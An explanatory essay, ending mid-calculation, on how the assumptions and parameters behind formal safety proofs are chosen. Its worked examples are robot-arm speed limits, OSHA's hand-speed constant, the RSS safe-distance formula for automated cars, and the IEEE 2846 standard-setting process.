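# Who chooses the assumptions inside formal AI safety guarantees, and how

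## What a formal safety guarantee assumes

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated safety property whenever stated assumptions hold. Engineers have written such proofs for cars, aircraft software and encryption schemes, and some researchers now want them for advanced AI. To write one, they describe the system mathematically, define harm exactly, and prove that the system as described never causes it. The proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including those nobody imagined, so it is stronger than testing, which only shows how a machine behaved in the situations the testers tried.

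An assumption is a statement about the world, the system or its users that the proof takes as given. Many assumptions contain a number, called a parameter, such as a braking rate or a delay in seconds. Someone has to choose the assumptions and their parameters before the proof can start, and if they choose badly, the proof can be free of errors but nearly worthless.

### A robot arm that stops in time

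Suppose a robot arm works at a bench beside a person. A sensor tracks the gap between the person and the space the arm could sweep through while braking. The arm needs half a second to stop once the sensor registers that someone is too near. The safety property is that a moving arm never touches anybody, and the assumption is that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.

A person moving at no more than 1.6 metres per second covers at most 0.8 metres in half a second. If the controller orders a stop as soon as the gap shrinks to 0.8 metres, the arm is at rest before that person can reach it. This proof is complete, and nothing that happens on the factory floor can make it wrong. But it doesn't cover somebody who lunges at 2.8 metres per second, who would cross the gap in under 0.3 seconds and meet an arm that is still moving.

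Real guarantees for robot arms have the same structure but more parts. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, software that sits between a robot's planner and its motors. In every control cycle, about 167 times a second on the test arm, the software adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of the planner's next step. It then computes the region that the arm could occupy before it comes to rest, and the region that each part of a nearby person's body could occupy in that time. In the simplest version, the arm takes the step only if the arm's region and the person's never overlap. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. Because the arm starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, safety carries over from each cycle to the next.

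The assumptions take up a page. One is that the error and delay in measuring the person's position stay within known bounds. Another is that no part of the person's body approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, a figure from the 2010 edition of a standard by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The arm is assumed to follow its planned path to within a known error, and the person is assumed not to actively move into contact that would hurt them. The software also needs a map of every surface against which the arm could trap someone, and somebody has to tell it when an unusually large person is working there.

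Proofs about cars also take this form. One example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a 2017 mathematical model from the driver-assistance firm Mobileye that defines when an automated car is driving safely enough not to cause a crash.

### What a failed assumption does to the numbers

Engineers often state a guarantee as a rate, for instance at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours. That rate is conditional as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the point about estimates of the danger from particle colliders: a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe on condition that the argument behind it is sound, and the probability people care about is a different one. The two are related by an elementary identity. Write A for "all the assumptions hold":

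P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A)

No probability exceeds 1, so putting 1 in place of P(A) and of P(harm given not A) can only make the right-hand side larger. That leaves a simple bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption fails)

Suppose the proof limits the arm to one failure in a billion hours (more than a hundred thousand years), and somebody moves faster than the assumed speed in one hour in ten thousand (roughly once in five years of single-shift work). The bound on the chance of failure in one hour of work is then 0.000000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000100001, or about one in ten thousand. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would change the bound only in the ninth decimal place, whereas halving the rate of fast movements would nearly halve it.

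The true risk may be well below this upper bound, since most sudden movements happen while the arm is somewhere else. A closer estimate requires the probability of harm when an assumption fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is generally the hardest term to estimate. In their illustration, a report's estimate for the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

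Robot engineers can at least try to measure the missing term. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the motion-tracking system with cameras and a learned model that predicts where a person's joints will be. They replayed the model's failed predictions in 265 billion random placements of a person around a simulated arm, and four placements ended in a dangerous contact. They combined this rate with the rate of failed predictions to calculate, with 99.999% confidence, an upper bound of 9.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours. Industrial collaborative robots commonly have to meet a level between one and ten per ten million hours, so the bound is just within the required range.

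The result depends on two further choices, both stated in the paper. The simulated person stands in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour, and the result would differ in a workplace where people are in its path more often. Thumm and colleagues also removed every movement faster than 2.0 metres per second from the test data, because the ISO standard assumes that such movements do not occur. The probability that one does occur must still be added, as in the bound above. They call their result necessary but not sufficient for certification.

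### Five kinds of assumption

The assumptions behind safety proofs fall into five kinds, and the arm has an example of each.

| Kind of assumption | Example for the robot arm |
|---|---|
| How others behave | Nobody reaches toward the arm faster than 1.6 m/s |
| How fast people and machines respond | The sensor reports a person's position within a known delay |
| What an attacker can do | Nobody feeds the controller false positions |
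| How accurate the model and the sensors are | Position errors stay within a known bound, and the map of tables and walls is complete |
| How much residual harm is acceptable | A light knock is tolerable and a crushed finger is not |

Unlike the other assumptions, residual harm is part of the definition of "safe" and doesn't describe the world, but somebody still has to choose it before the proof can start.

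Measurement can settle most questions about machines. An engineer can time the brakes a thousand times or check the sensor against a tape measure, and people who disagree about the result can repeat the test. Mistakes do get into standards, but further tests can correct them. For example, ISO's basic method for limiting the force of a collision uses half the robot's total mass as its effective mass in the collision, and Thumm and colleagues cite experiments showing that this is incorrect.

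Assumptions about human behaviour are harder to set, because measurement yields a range of speeds and someone must decide how much of it to cover. The figure of 1.6 metres per second has a well-documented history in American rules for stamping presses, machines that close on sheet metal with tens or hundreds of tons of force. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, requires a minimum distance between the press and the buttons that start it, so that an operator cannot reach back in before the press has closed. The formula in OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* is a simpler version of the arm's proof. It multiplies 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second by the closing time to get the minimum distance.

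*Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces the constant to a 1935 experiment in which a researcher named Löbl timed five men at a mock press. The fastest reached 1.58 metres per second, and Löbl rounded up. Garnett and colleagues repeated the test with sixty students, chosen because young people have the fastest hands. When the buttons were at waist height, 95% of the students stayed below 1.51 metres per second, so the constant was still high enough. When the buttons were at shoulder height, the corresponding speed was 2.825 metres per second, and the constant protected fewer than one in ten. Any laboratory can check these speeds, but no measurement can show that a 95% cutoff is fair to the fastest twentieth of workers, whom it leaves out. Garnett and colleagues describe the cutoff as a compromise between protection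 and practicality.

A threat model describes the attacker that a system must withstand, including the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. Data help less with assumptions about attackers because a deliberate adversary looks for the case that the proof leaves out, so a low rate of past attacks is poor evidence about the future. None of SARA shield's listed assumptions concerns sabotage. That may be reasonable for a factory with a locked door, but it is a judgement about who should keep saboteurs away.

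The acceptable level of harm is a value judgement that measurement can only inform. SARA shield allows a blunt part of the robot to hit a person's hand with a contact energy of up to 0.49 joules, about what a 100-gram apple gains in falling half a metre. The limit for the face is 0.11 joules. If a sharp edge could pin the hand against a table, the limit for the hand drops to 0.02 joules. These limits are based on experiments on pain and skin damage, whose results differ considerably. Even if the results agreed, they would not settle whether a worker should have to put up with knocks from a machine so that it can run faster.

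### Why people disagree about the choice

A stricter assumption requires the machine to cope with faster people, less accurate sensors or cleverer attackers. This makes the proof worth more because it covers more of what can happen, but it also makes the product slower, more expensive or impossible. At 2.0 metres per second, the arm in the example has to stop when a person is a full metre away. *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) found that covering 95% of people in their twenties whose hands are free, with no buttons to hold down, would take a constant of 3.5 to 3.9 metres per second. At 3.9 metres per second, the arm would have to stop when a person is almost two metres away, so it could not share a bench with anyone.

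Thumm and colleagues compared how much of its motion a robot arm could complete under different safety rules. They recorded six people doing bench work, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and then simulated the arm beside them. An arm that stopped whenever any part of the body came within 1.17 metres of its base completed 6.8% of the motion that an unrestricted arm would have completed. An arm that tracked the person and stopped at the last safe moment completed 59.2%. SARA shield, which also allows contact below the energy limits, completed 92.6%. All three are provably safe under the team's assumptions. The gain from the first rule to the second came from better tracking and better mathematics, without reducing anyone's protection. The gain from the second to the third came largely from changing what counts as harm, and from assuming that people do not push themselves into the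 arm.

The faster arm lets the manufacturer sell more robots and the factory owner get more output, but the worker bears most of the harm if the assumption fails. A buyer who reads "provably safe" on a brochure can't learn from that phrase who benefits and who is at risk.

Several parties might choose the assumptions. The developer knows the machine best, but also has a reason to prefer assumptions that help sell it. A standards committee spreads the decision over many firms and experts. One such committee wrote the current ISO standard on safeguards, *Safety of machinery* (2024), which does not cover running, jumping, falling or anyone under 14. Users of the standard must confirm that their machine is within its assumptions. They also have some freedom over the numbers. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the standard contains one speed for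 arms and hands, 2.0 metres per second, and another for walking, 1.6 metres per second.

A number that a regulator makes binding is still open to pressure. OSHA's 1971 press rule banned operators from putting their hands in the press at all. The metalworking industry petitioned against the ban, an OSHA study concluded that missing guards were a greater danger than operators reaching in late, and the agency dropped the ban in 1973. In 1974 it added the hand-speed formula to restore some of the lost protection. The government's research institute for occupational safety warned employers in 1987 that the formula's hand-speed constant did not protect every worker, but the constant was still in the rule three decades later.

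A legislature can write a limit into statute, but it more often hands the task to an agency, as Congress did with OSHA. In principle, the people at risk can also take part directly. ISO lists trade unions and consumers among the groups that could have helped draft its standard, though this is not evidence that they did. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which a proof about an AI's behaviour holds relative to a mathematical model of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that society's risk criteria "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

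## How the safe following distance turns a worst case into numbers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the robot arm's reasoning to a public road, where the hazard is another car whose brakes nobody has inspected. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) presented the model for Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and the only sure way to avoid that position is not to drive. RSS therefore requires only that an automated car never cause a crash and that it drive carefully enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

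The word "reasonable" comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Its duty of care requires anyone doing something that could hurt others to take reasonable care, and courts decide what that means case by case. A driver who allowed for everything other drivers could physically do would be unable to drive at all, so people plan for a worst case that leaves out the wildest behaviour. RSS puts that worst case into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the formulas to match human judgement about who is to blame for a crash, but also to permit brisk, ordinary driving, since a car that waits for enormous gaps blocks traffic and confuses people. These aims conflict, so whoever picks the numbers has to balance them.

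They wanted a proof because testing takes too long. They estimate that human driving leads to a fatal crash about once in a million hours, and assume the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take around thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

### Two cars in one lane

The first of RSS's five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The others cover reckless cutting in, right of way, poor visibility, and the duty to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

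Suppose two cars drive forwards along a single lane and the one in front brakes suddenly. In the worst case, the rear car happens to be speeding up at that moment. It goes on speeding up until it responds, and then it brakes as gently as it ever would in such a situation. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision. It depends on two speeds and four parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Whom or what it concerns |
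|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | The automated car, which measures its own speed |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | The car ahead, as the sensors see it |
| ρ (rho) | Response time: the delay before the rear car starts to brake | The automated car's sensors, computer and brakes |
| a | Highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | The automated car's motor and software |
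| b_min | Weakest braking that the rear car will apply after that | The automated car's brakes and tyres, and the road under them |
| b_max | Hardest braking that the front car will apply | A stranger, and the stranger's car |

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ². Its speed has then risen to v_r + ρ·a.

A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it covers v²/(2·b). The rear car's braking distance is therefore (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). The front car brakes from the start and covers v_f²/(2·b_max).

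The gap has to make up the difference between what the rear car covers and what the front car covers:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

This calculation compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their proof (b_min is smaller than b_max). Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest when both cars have stopped.

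RSS also needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too short, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. The car has to react within the response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that starts from a safe gap and always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards. Like the argument for the robot arm, this one goes from one safe moment to the next.

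Unlike older safety systems, the RSS formula accounts for the possibility that the front car will brake. Automatic emergency braking typically acts when the cars are one or two seconds from colliding at their current speeds. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car doing 10 metres per second behind another doing 9.99. The gap closes by a centimetre a second, so a system with a two-second threshold would not brake until the cars were two centimetres apart. With the most cautious values in the next table, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of about 26 metres for the same two cars.

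### From braking rates to traffic jams

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and b_max is 8 metres per second squared, the front car stops in 56 metres. If the rear car takes one second to respond and accelerates during that second at a = 3 metres per second squared, it covers 31.5 metres and reaches 33 metres per second before it brakes. With b_min at 4 metres per second squared, it then needs another 136 metres to stop. The safe distance is the rear car's total of about 167 metres minus the front car's 56, or about 111 metres.

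At a given speed, a longer gap also reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the distance d at speed v, the lane carries 3,600·v/(d + 5) cars an hour.

| Rule | Gap at 30 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 s, b_min = 4 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| ρ = 0.5 s, b_min = 4 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Two-second rule of thumb | 60 m | 1,660 |
| ρ = 0.5 s, b_min = 6 m/s² | 42 m | 2,310 |

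The 42-metre gap lets through two and a half times as many cars as the 111-metre gap, but it depends on a promise that the car will respond in half a second and brake at 6 metres per second squared whenever it has to. With the cautious values in the top row, driving more slowly adds little capacity. The lane peaks at about 1,150 cars an hour, with everyone driving at 40 km/h.

With b_min at 4, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds between five and six metres to the gap, although a car at this speed travels only three metres in that time. The rest comes from the assumption that the car speeds up during the response time and so needs more distance to brake.

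Response time can also change during a journey. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that send some of their computing, such as path planning, to a remote server over a wireless link. This saves energy but slows the car's reactions. The software recalculates the safe distance using the longer response time, and the car uses the server freely only while the gap is at least that long. If the gap is shorter but still long enough for the onboard computer's response time plus the time needed to switch, the car prepares its own planner to take over. In a dangerous situation, it always uses the onboard computer. These rules reduce the time the car can spend using the server.

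### Where the published values come from

An automated car cannot detect how good the brakes of the car ahead are, so somebody has to decide what it may assume. If b_max is set very high, the assumption almost never fails, but as b_max grows without limit, the last term of the formula vanishes and the automated car has to treat every moving car as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not claim to know the right values and concluded that regulation should set reasonable ones, possibly different for human drivers and for wet or icy roads. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* leaves the choice to discussions among industry and standards bodies, "likely facilitated by regulators", and a committee of the engineering association IEEE later took on part of that work. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters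 as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, released an open software library for RSS checks before that discussion had finished, so its developers had to choose starting values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* explains how they did so. They set the car's own response time to one second. For other cars they used two seconds, because the software cannot tell whether a person or a computer is driving them. The braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb taught in German driving schools.

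The same document says that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, and it questions whether anyone could hold drivers to less than their brakes allow. But it also warns that too wide a gap between the weakest and hardest braking would prevent the car from joining dense traffic. The 8 therefore represents reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which covers what a system must expect others to do but not everything that is physically possible.

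If the front car brakes at 12 m/s², the proof no longer applies, but the cars may not crash. With the 111-metre gap, a rear car that was holding a steady speed, responded within its one second and braked at 8 m/s² would need only 49 metres. The other pessimistic assumptions left enough room to make up for the one that failed, although nobody had proved that they would. With the 42-metre gap and a half-second response, the same stop needs 34 metres, so the spare distance falls from 62 metres to 8. A developer who makes each parameter more realistic therefore also loses much of this unplanned protection.

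Intel's values for sideways movement show even more clearly how usefulness can determine an assumption. Two cars side by side in three-metre lanes each have about half a metre between their side and the lane line. If the automated car had to allow for a neighbour swerving as sharply as a car can, it could never pass anyone. Intel's developers therefore worked backwards from the half metre. They assumed that a neighbour accelerates sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared during the two-second response time and then corrects at 0.8, moving exactly half a metre in total. They note that much higher sideways accelerations are physically possible. The values therefore describe how people would have to drive for RSS cars to overtake them, whether or not people actually drive that way.

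The assumption that the rear car is speeding up raises a similar difficulty. In Intel's example of a city street at 50 km/h, with a two-second response time, adding an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared doubles the safe distance from about 40 metres to about 80. By the end of those two seconds, the hypothetical car is doing 79 km/h. German drivers commonly keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which here would be 25 metres. Intel's developers considered using the car's planned acceleration instead but decided against it, partly because a car can pick up speed unplanned, for instance downhill, and partly because a legal minimum distance would apply regardless of the plan.

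Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tried a version of that remedy. They took 6,146 episodes of car-following from recordings of Shanghai freeway driving, 223 of them near-crashes, and simulated automated cars in place of the human followers. In the modified formula, they replaced the maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, and added a small gap for standing still. Cars using it drove faster and closer than cars using the original formula. They also did better than the human drivers in most of the near-crashes. With one of the two controllers, the average shortest time to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds. The change made the cars' acceleration less stable, so the team had to adjust the controllers. One member of the team worked at Intel's laboratory in China. For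 the top row of the table above, removing the assumed acceleration would shorten the gap from 111 to 86 metres. The proof would then depend on the car not speeding up in the second before it responds, which the manufacturer can at least enforce in software.

Other published values give very different gaps. An example in the introductory paper *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) uses Intel's braking rates with a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, the resulting gap is 70 metres, compared with 116 metres using Intel's values. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers braking and acceleration limits from how the surrounding vehicles have been moving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) describes fitting all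 the parameters to recorded driving by optimisation. Fitting replaces opinion with data, but ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops, so a value of b_max learned from it may describe how hard people usually brake, whereas the proof requires a limit on how hard they could brake.

Decades of experiments have measured how long drivers take to start braking. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) cites a well-known review that put this time at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for brake lights and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Critics objected that the time depends on the traffic situation. None of these figures is the right value of ρ for a human driver, because the formula assumes steady braking from the end of the response time, and people tend to press the pedal too gently at first. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*,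 cite measurements of 2.2 to 2.3 seconds before drivers reach full braking, and settle on 2 seconds as a compromise.

Before RSS existed, Althoff and Lösch studied whether a car that always kept a provably safe distance could fit into real traffic. They took recordings of thousands of vehicles on an American highway and a boulevard, and treated each vehicle as if it were automated but drove exactly as its human driver had. With a two-second response time, 61% of the highway gaps they counted were too short, compared with only 1% at 0.3 seconds. Just after another vehicle had merged, 14% of the highway gaps were too short even for an automated car with the 0.3-second response time, and 79% were too short for a human. They concluded that automated cars could drive safely at the distances people already keep.

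That conclusion depends heavily on Althoff and Lösch's assumption that all vehicles on the same dry road brake equally hard, at 8 metres per second squared. They also assumed that the rear car holds its speed until it brakes. For two cars at equal speeds, the braking terms then cancel, and the safe distance is speed times response time, or 9 metres at 30 metres per second. If the rear car's guaranteed braking were only 4 metres per second squared, it would need 65 metres, and fewer of the recorded gaps would have passed.

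The formula also leaves out the car behind. Under RSS, a driver who runs into the back of a properly braking automated car is at fault, but the automated car's passengers can still be hurt. Qi (2024), in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, points out that human drivers who follow too closely can force an automated car to choose between hitting the car in front and being hit from behind. He proposes leaving an extra gap in front so that the automated car can brake more moderately. He calculates that if half the cars on the road were automated and did this, the risk from human error would fall by 80%, though the road's capacity would also fall somewhat. So on a road shared with human drivers, the distance that keeps an automated car free of blame may be shorter than the one that best prevents crashes.

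### Ice, hills and better brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) compared the formula with the physics of real roads. Intel, which owned RSS through Mobileye, employed Weast and paid for the research. The team therefore had a reason to prefer repairing the model to abandoning it, but their findings were unfavorable.

They began with a collision that the RSS formula misses. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Althoff and Lösch had already plotted such a case. The front car is 20 metres ahead, travelling at 20 metres per second, and brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared. The rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second, responds after one second and brakes at 10 metres per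 second squared. Without a collision, the rear car would stop after 75 metres, and the front car would stop 87 metres from where the rear car began, leaving a gap of 12 metres. However, they collide just under 1.9 seconds after the front car starts to brake. Assuming no acceleration during the response time, the RSS formula gives a minimum initial gap of 8 metres in this case, while avoiding the crash requires almost 24 metres.

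Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for such cases. It gives the gap needed to keep the two cars apart until their speeds match, which is when they are closest. The safe distance is the larger of the two results. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, likewise takes the larger of two bounds.

The original proof was sound, since it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. With values like 4 and 8 the problem cannot arise, because a front car that brakes more gently than b_max is always further ahead than the formula expects. It arises when a developer lowers b_max to shorten the gap, say behind a lorry known to have weak brakes. That change looks harmless but can violate the proof's assumption.

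The two braking rates depend on the road as well as the car. Friction between tyre and road limits how hard any car can brake, and the limit is the friction coefficient multiplied by the force pressing the tyre down. Koopman and colleagues note that the coefficient can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot cap the front car's braking without also restricting which tyres people may fit.

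Braking takes longer downhill because gravity pulls the car forward. On a slope that drops one metre in ten, a friction coefficient of 0.1 gives just enough friction to cancel that pull, so a moving car cannot slow down. Turning also uses grip. In the simplest tyre model, a car that uses 60% of its grip to turn has 80% left for braking.

The two cars may also face different conditions. The front car might brake on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind it, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. Koopman and colleagues cite a road that became slippery when a lorry spilled slime eels on it. Brakes can overheat or get wet. A boulder can fall in front of the lead car and stop it faster than any brakes could.

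Assuming the worst about all of this would restore much of the guarantee, but it would remove nearly all permissiveness, which is how freely a system can act without breaking its safety rule. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a half-second response time, across a range of braking abilities. The distances run from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor grip, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one whose braking has no upper limit. A lane in which every car kept 727 metres would carry about 120 cars an hour. Even that distance would not cover every case the researchers thought of. In an icy valley, the front car might slide through the bottom and up the far side, then back down into the car behind it.

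### Many small proofs

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is meant to work in, such as roads, weather and speeds. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing that domain into many smaller ones, each covering a narrow range of conditions. One might be "Dry, flat, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour" and another "steep hill with ice". Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case in each small domain and can then test that case physically. While driving, the car estimates which domain it is in and keeps the matching distance. If conditions fall outside every domain, the car falls back on defensive behaviour such as stopping.

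Separate domains recover most of the lost permissiveness. At 25 metres per second, an automated car following one that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) needs a gap of 40.5 metres if it can count on braking at 0.6 g or more, and 695 metres if it can count on only 0.05 g. The car then keeps the longer distance only when it has reason to suspect ice.

Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not remove the uncertainty. They chose not to put probabilities into the RSS formula, because that would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also reject using worst-case limits that are only probably true, which they say "simply buries the problem". Their scheme confines all the probability to the choice of domain. For example, the car can switch to its icy-road distance before it detects any ice if the temperature is falling and the map shows a bridge. It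 can also slow down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may be running after it.

In the previous section's bound on harm, picking the wrong domain is the failed assumption, and its probability has to be added to whatever bound the proof guarantees. A car that mistakes black ice for dry road keeps a distance of 40 metres when it may need nearly 700. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could occasionally test its brakes to check its grip, and they leave the mathematics of switching between domains to later work. Somebody also has to draw the boundaries between domains and decide how sure a car must be that the road is dry before it closes up to 40 metres. Koopman and colleagues recommend that developers go to governments and standards organisations for guidance on balancing safety and permissiveness.

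## How a standards body agreed on assumptions for automated driving

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also writes technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. In December 2019 it approved a project on how automated vehicles make driving decisions. The project's chair was Jack Weast, an Intel engineer and Mobileye vice president who had co-written the study of RSS on ice and hills.

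Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019) described a planned standard that would contain a mathematical model of safe driving, which local governments could adjust, and tools for testing cars against it. Intel would contribute RSS as the starting point, and IEEE expected to publish within a year. It took 28 months. The core of the final standard, IEEE 2846-2022, is a list of the behaviours by other road users that any model of safe driving has to consider, and the standard doesn't prescribe a model itself.

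### Two patented models

The chipmaker NVIDIA had a rival model called Safety Force Field. It calculates the space each road user would pass through while braking to a stop, and the automated car must act before its own space overlaps with anyone else's.

Both companies attended the group's first meeting, at Intel's offices in San Jose on 30 January 2020. Nine organisations committed to taking part, according to the published minutes (IEEE, 2020). Six were chip companies, and the others were the Chinese technology firm Baidu, the consultancy Exponent and National Taiwan University. The parts supplier Bosch intended to join but had the wrong kind of membership. Waymo, the robotaxi company, was undecided.

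IEEE's staff then asked about patents. Intel held some on RSS and had applied for more, and NVIDIA had applied for patents on Safety Force Field. Both companies promised letters of assurance, in which a patent holder tells IEEE whether it will license the patents that users of a standard need, either free or at a reasonable rate. IEEE SA, its standards arm, does not judge whether a rate is reasonable. A standard built on either model could therefore have left every other company negotiating a licence with a competitor.

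After engineers from Intel and NVIDIA had presented their models, someone not named in the minutes proposed seeking consensus on "reasonable assumptions and parameters outside the context of any specific formal model". The recorded reason was that nearly all formal models need such assumptions. RSS and Safety Force Field, for example, both need an assumption about how hard the car ahead might brake, however they use it. The group asked five people to narrow the project's scope, among them Weast and Philip Koopman, the lead author of the study on ice and hills.

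By the summer the project had a new title and a new aim. According to a status report by IEEE (2020), the aim was to produce a minimum set of reasonable assumptions, methods for checking that a model uses them, and one example model. The finished standard instead has several examples in its annexes.

Four task forces, later five, worked in parallel. One chose the driving scenarios, and another compared existing models for common features. The others included one on definitions and one on overlaps with other standards. Member organisations commented on a first draft and resolved the comments in a week of online meetings. IEEE planned to ballot a later draft in the second quarter of 2021, with a 60-day public review at the same time (IEEE, 2021). The ballot group was still considering revisions in January 2022. IEEE's standards board approved the text on 24 March, and IEEE (2022) gives 22 April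 as the publication date.

### One organisation, one vote

The working group's members were organisations with one vote each, so Intel could not outvote the others by sending more engineers, and independent experts had no vote. To vote, an organisation has to join IEEE SA as a corporate member and then join the group, though outsiders can attend a single meeting as observers (IEEE, 2023).

Weast told Fierce Electronics in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that about thirty organisations adopted the standard. In a proposal for US regulation written a year earlier, Vincent (2021) names thirty participants besides Intel and Mobileye. Most make chips, cars, car parts or driving software, but two are universities and one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body that works on measurement. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic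 Safety Administration (NHTSA), chose not to join, although it sent a speaker.

The list contains no insurer, no road-safety charity, and no group representing pedestrians or cyclists, whose behaviour the standard makes assumptions about. Another standards body had already used a wider panel for UL 4600, a standard for how developers should argue that an automated vehicle is safe. That panel's 32 voting members included two insurers and the US Department of Transportation (Yoshida, 2020, in *AV*).

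A membership list shows who could vote, but not what each member asked for. The group's public IEEE archive has minutes only from the first meeting, so an outsider can't find out which company wanted a scenario added or dropped, or how hard anyone fought over it. Weast said that every member of the working group had approved the result.

Weast stepped down soon after publication, and the chair passed to companies that run automated vehicles or sell rides in them. Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over as acting chair in 2022. Kevin Gay of Uber was chair by January 2023, and Favaro was back as interim chair by May 2026. By then the group had shrunk. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. The list no longer includes Intel or Mobileye, and it has no universities or government bodies. Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

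### What the standard requires

The standard depends on its definition of reasonably foreseeable behaviour. An overview by IEEE (2022) calls behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition doesn't specify a rate, and what counts as measurable depends on how long people have been observing, since rare behaviour eventually appears in a large enough set of recordings.

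The group applied this definition to seven common situations. For each one, it asked which properties of another road user's movement could bring that person or vehicle closer to the automated car, and it required an assumed limit on each of those. The overview gives these examples:

| Situation | Whose behaviour | What needs a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | The road user ahead | Hardest braking |
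| Driving between two others | The road user behind | Highest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| Driving beside someone | The neighbour | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Someone crossing the road | The pedestrian or cyclist | Speed, rate of turning, response time |

The first row is b_max in the RSS formula. The second row covers the driver behind, whom the formula leaves out. The other three situations are meeting oncoming traffic, crossing a junction with a clear view, and crossing a junction with a blocked view.

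The standard doesn't give a value for any of these limits or set a pass mark for a scenario. According to IEEE's working-group page, perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope, and the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios".

### A pedestrian at the kerb

A simple calculation for the crossing scenario shows how much depends on the missing values. Suppose a person stands three metres from the car's path and may start towards it at any moment. At an assumed top speed of w metres per second, the person reaches the path after T = 3/w seconds. The car travels at speed u, responds after ρ seconds and brakes at rate b, so it needs u·ρ + u²/(2·b) metres to stop.

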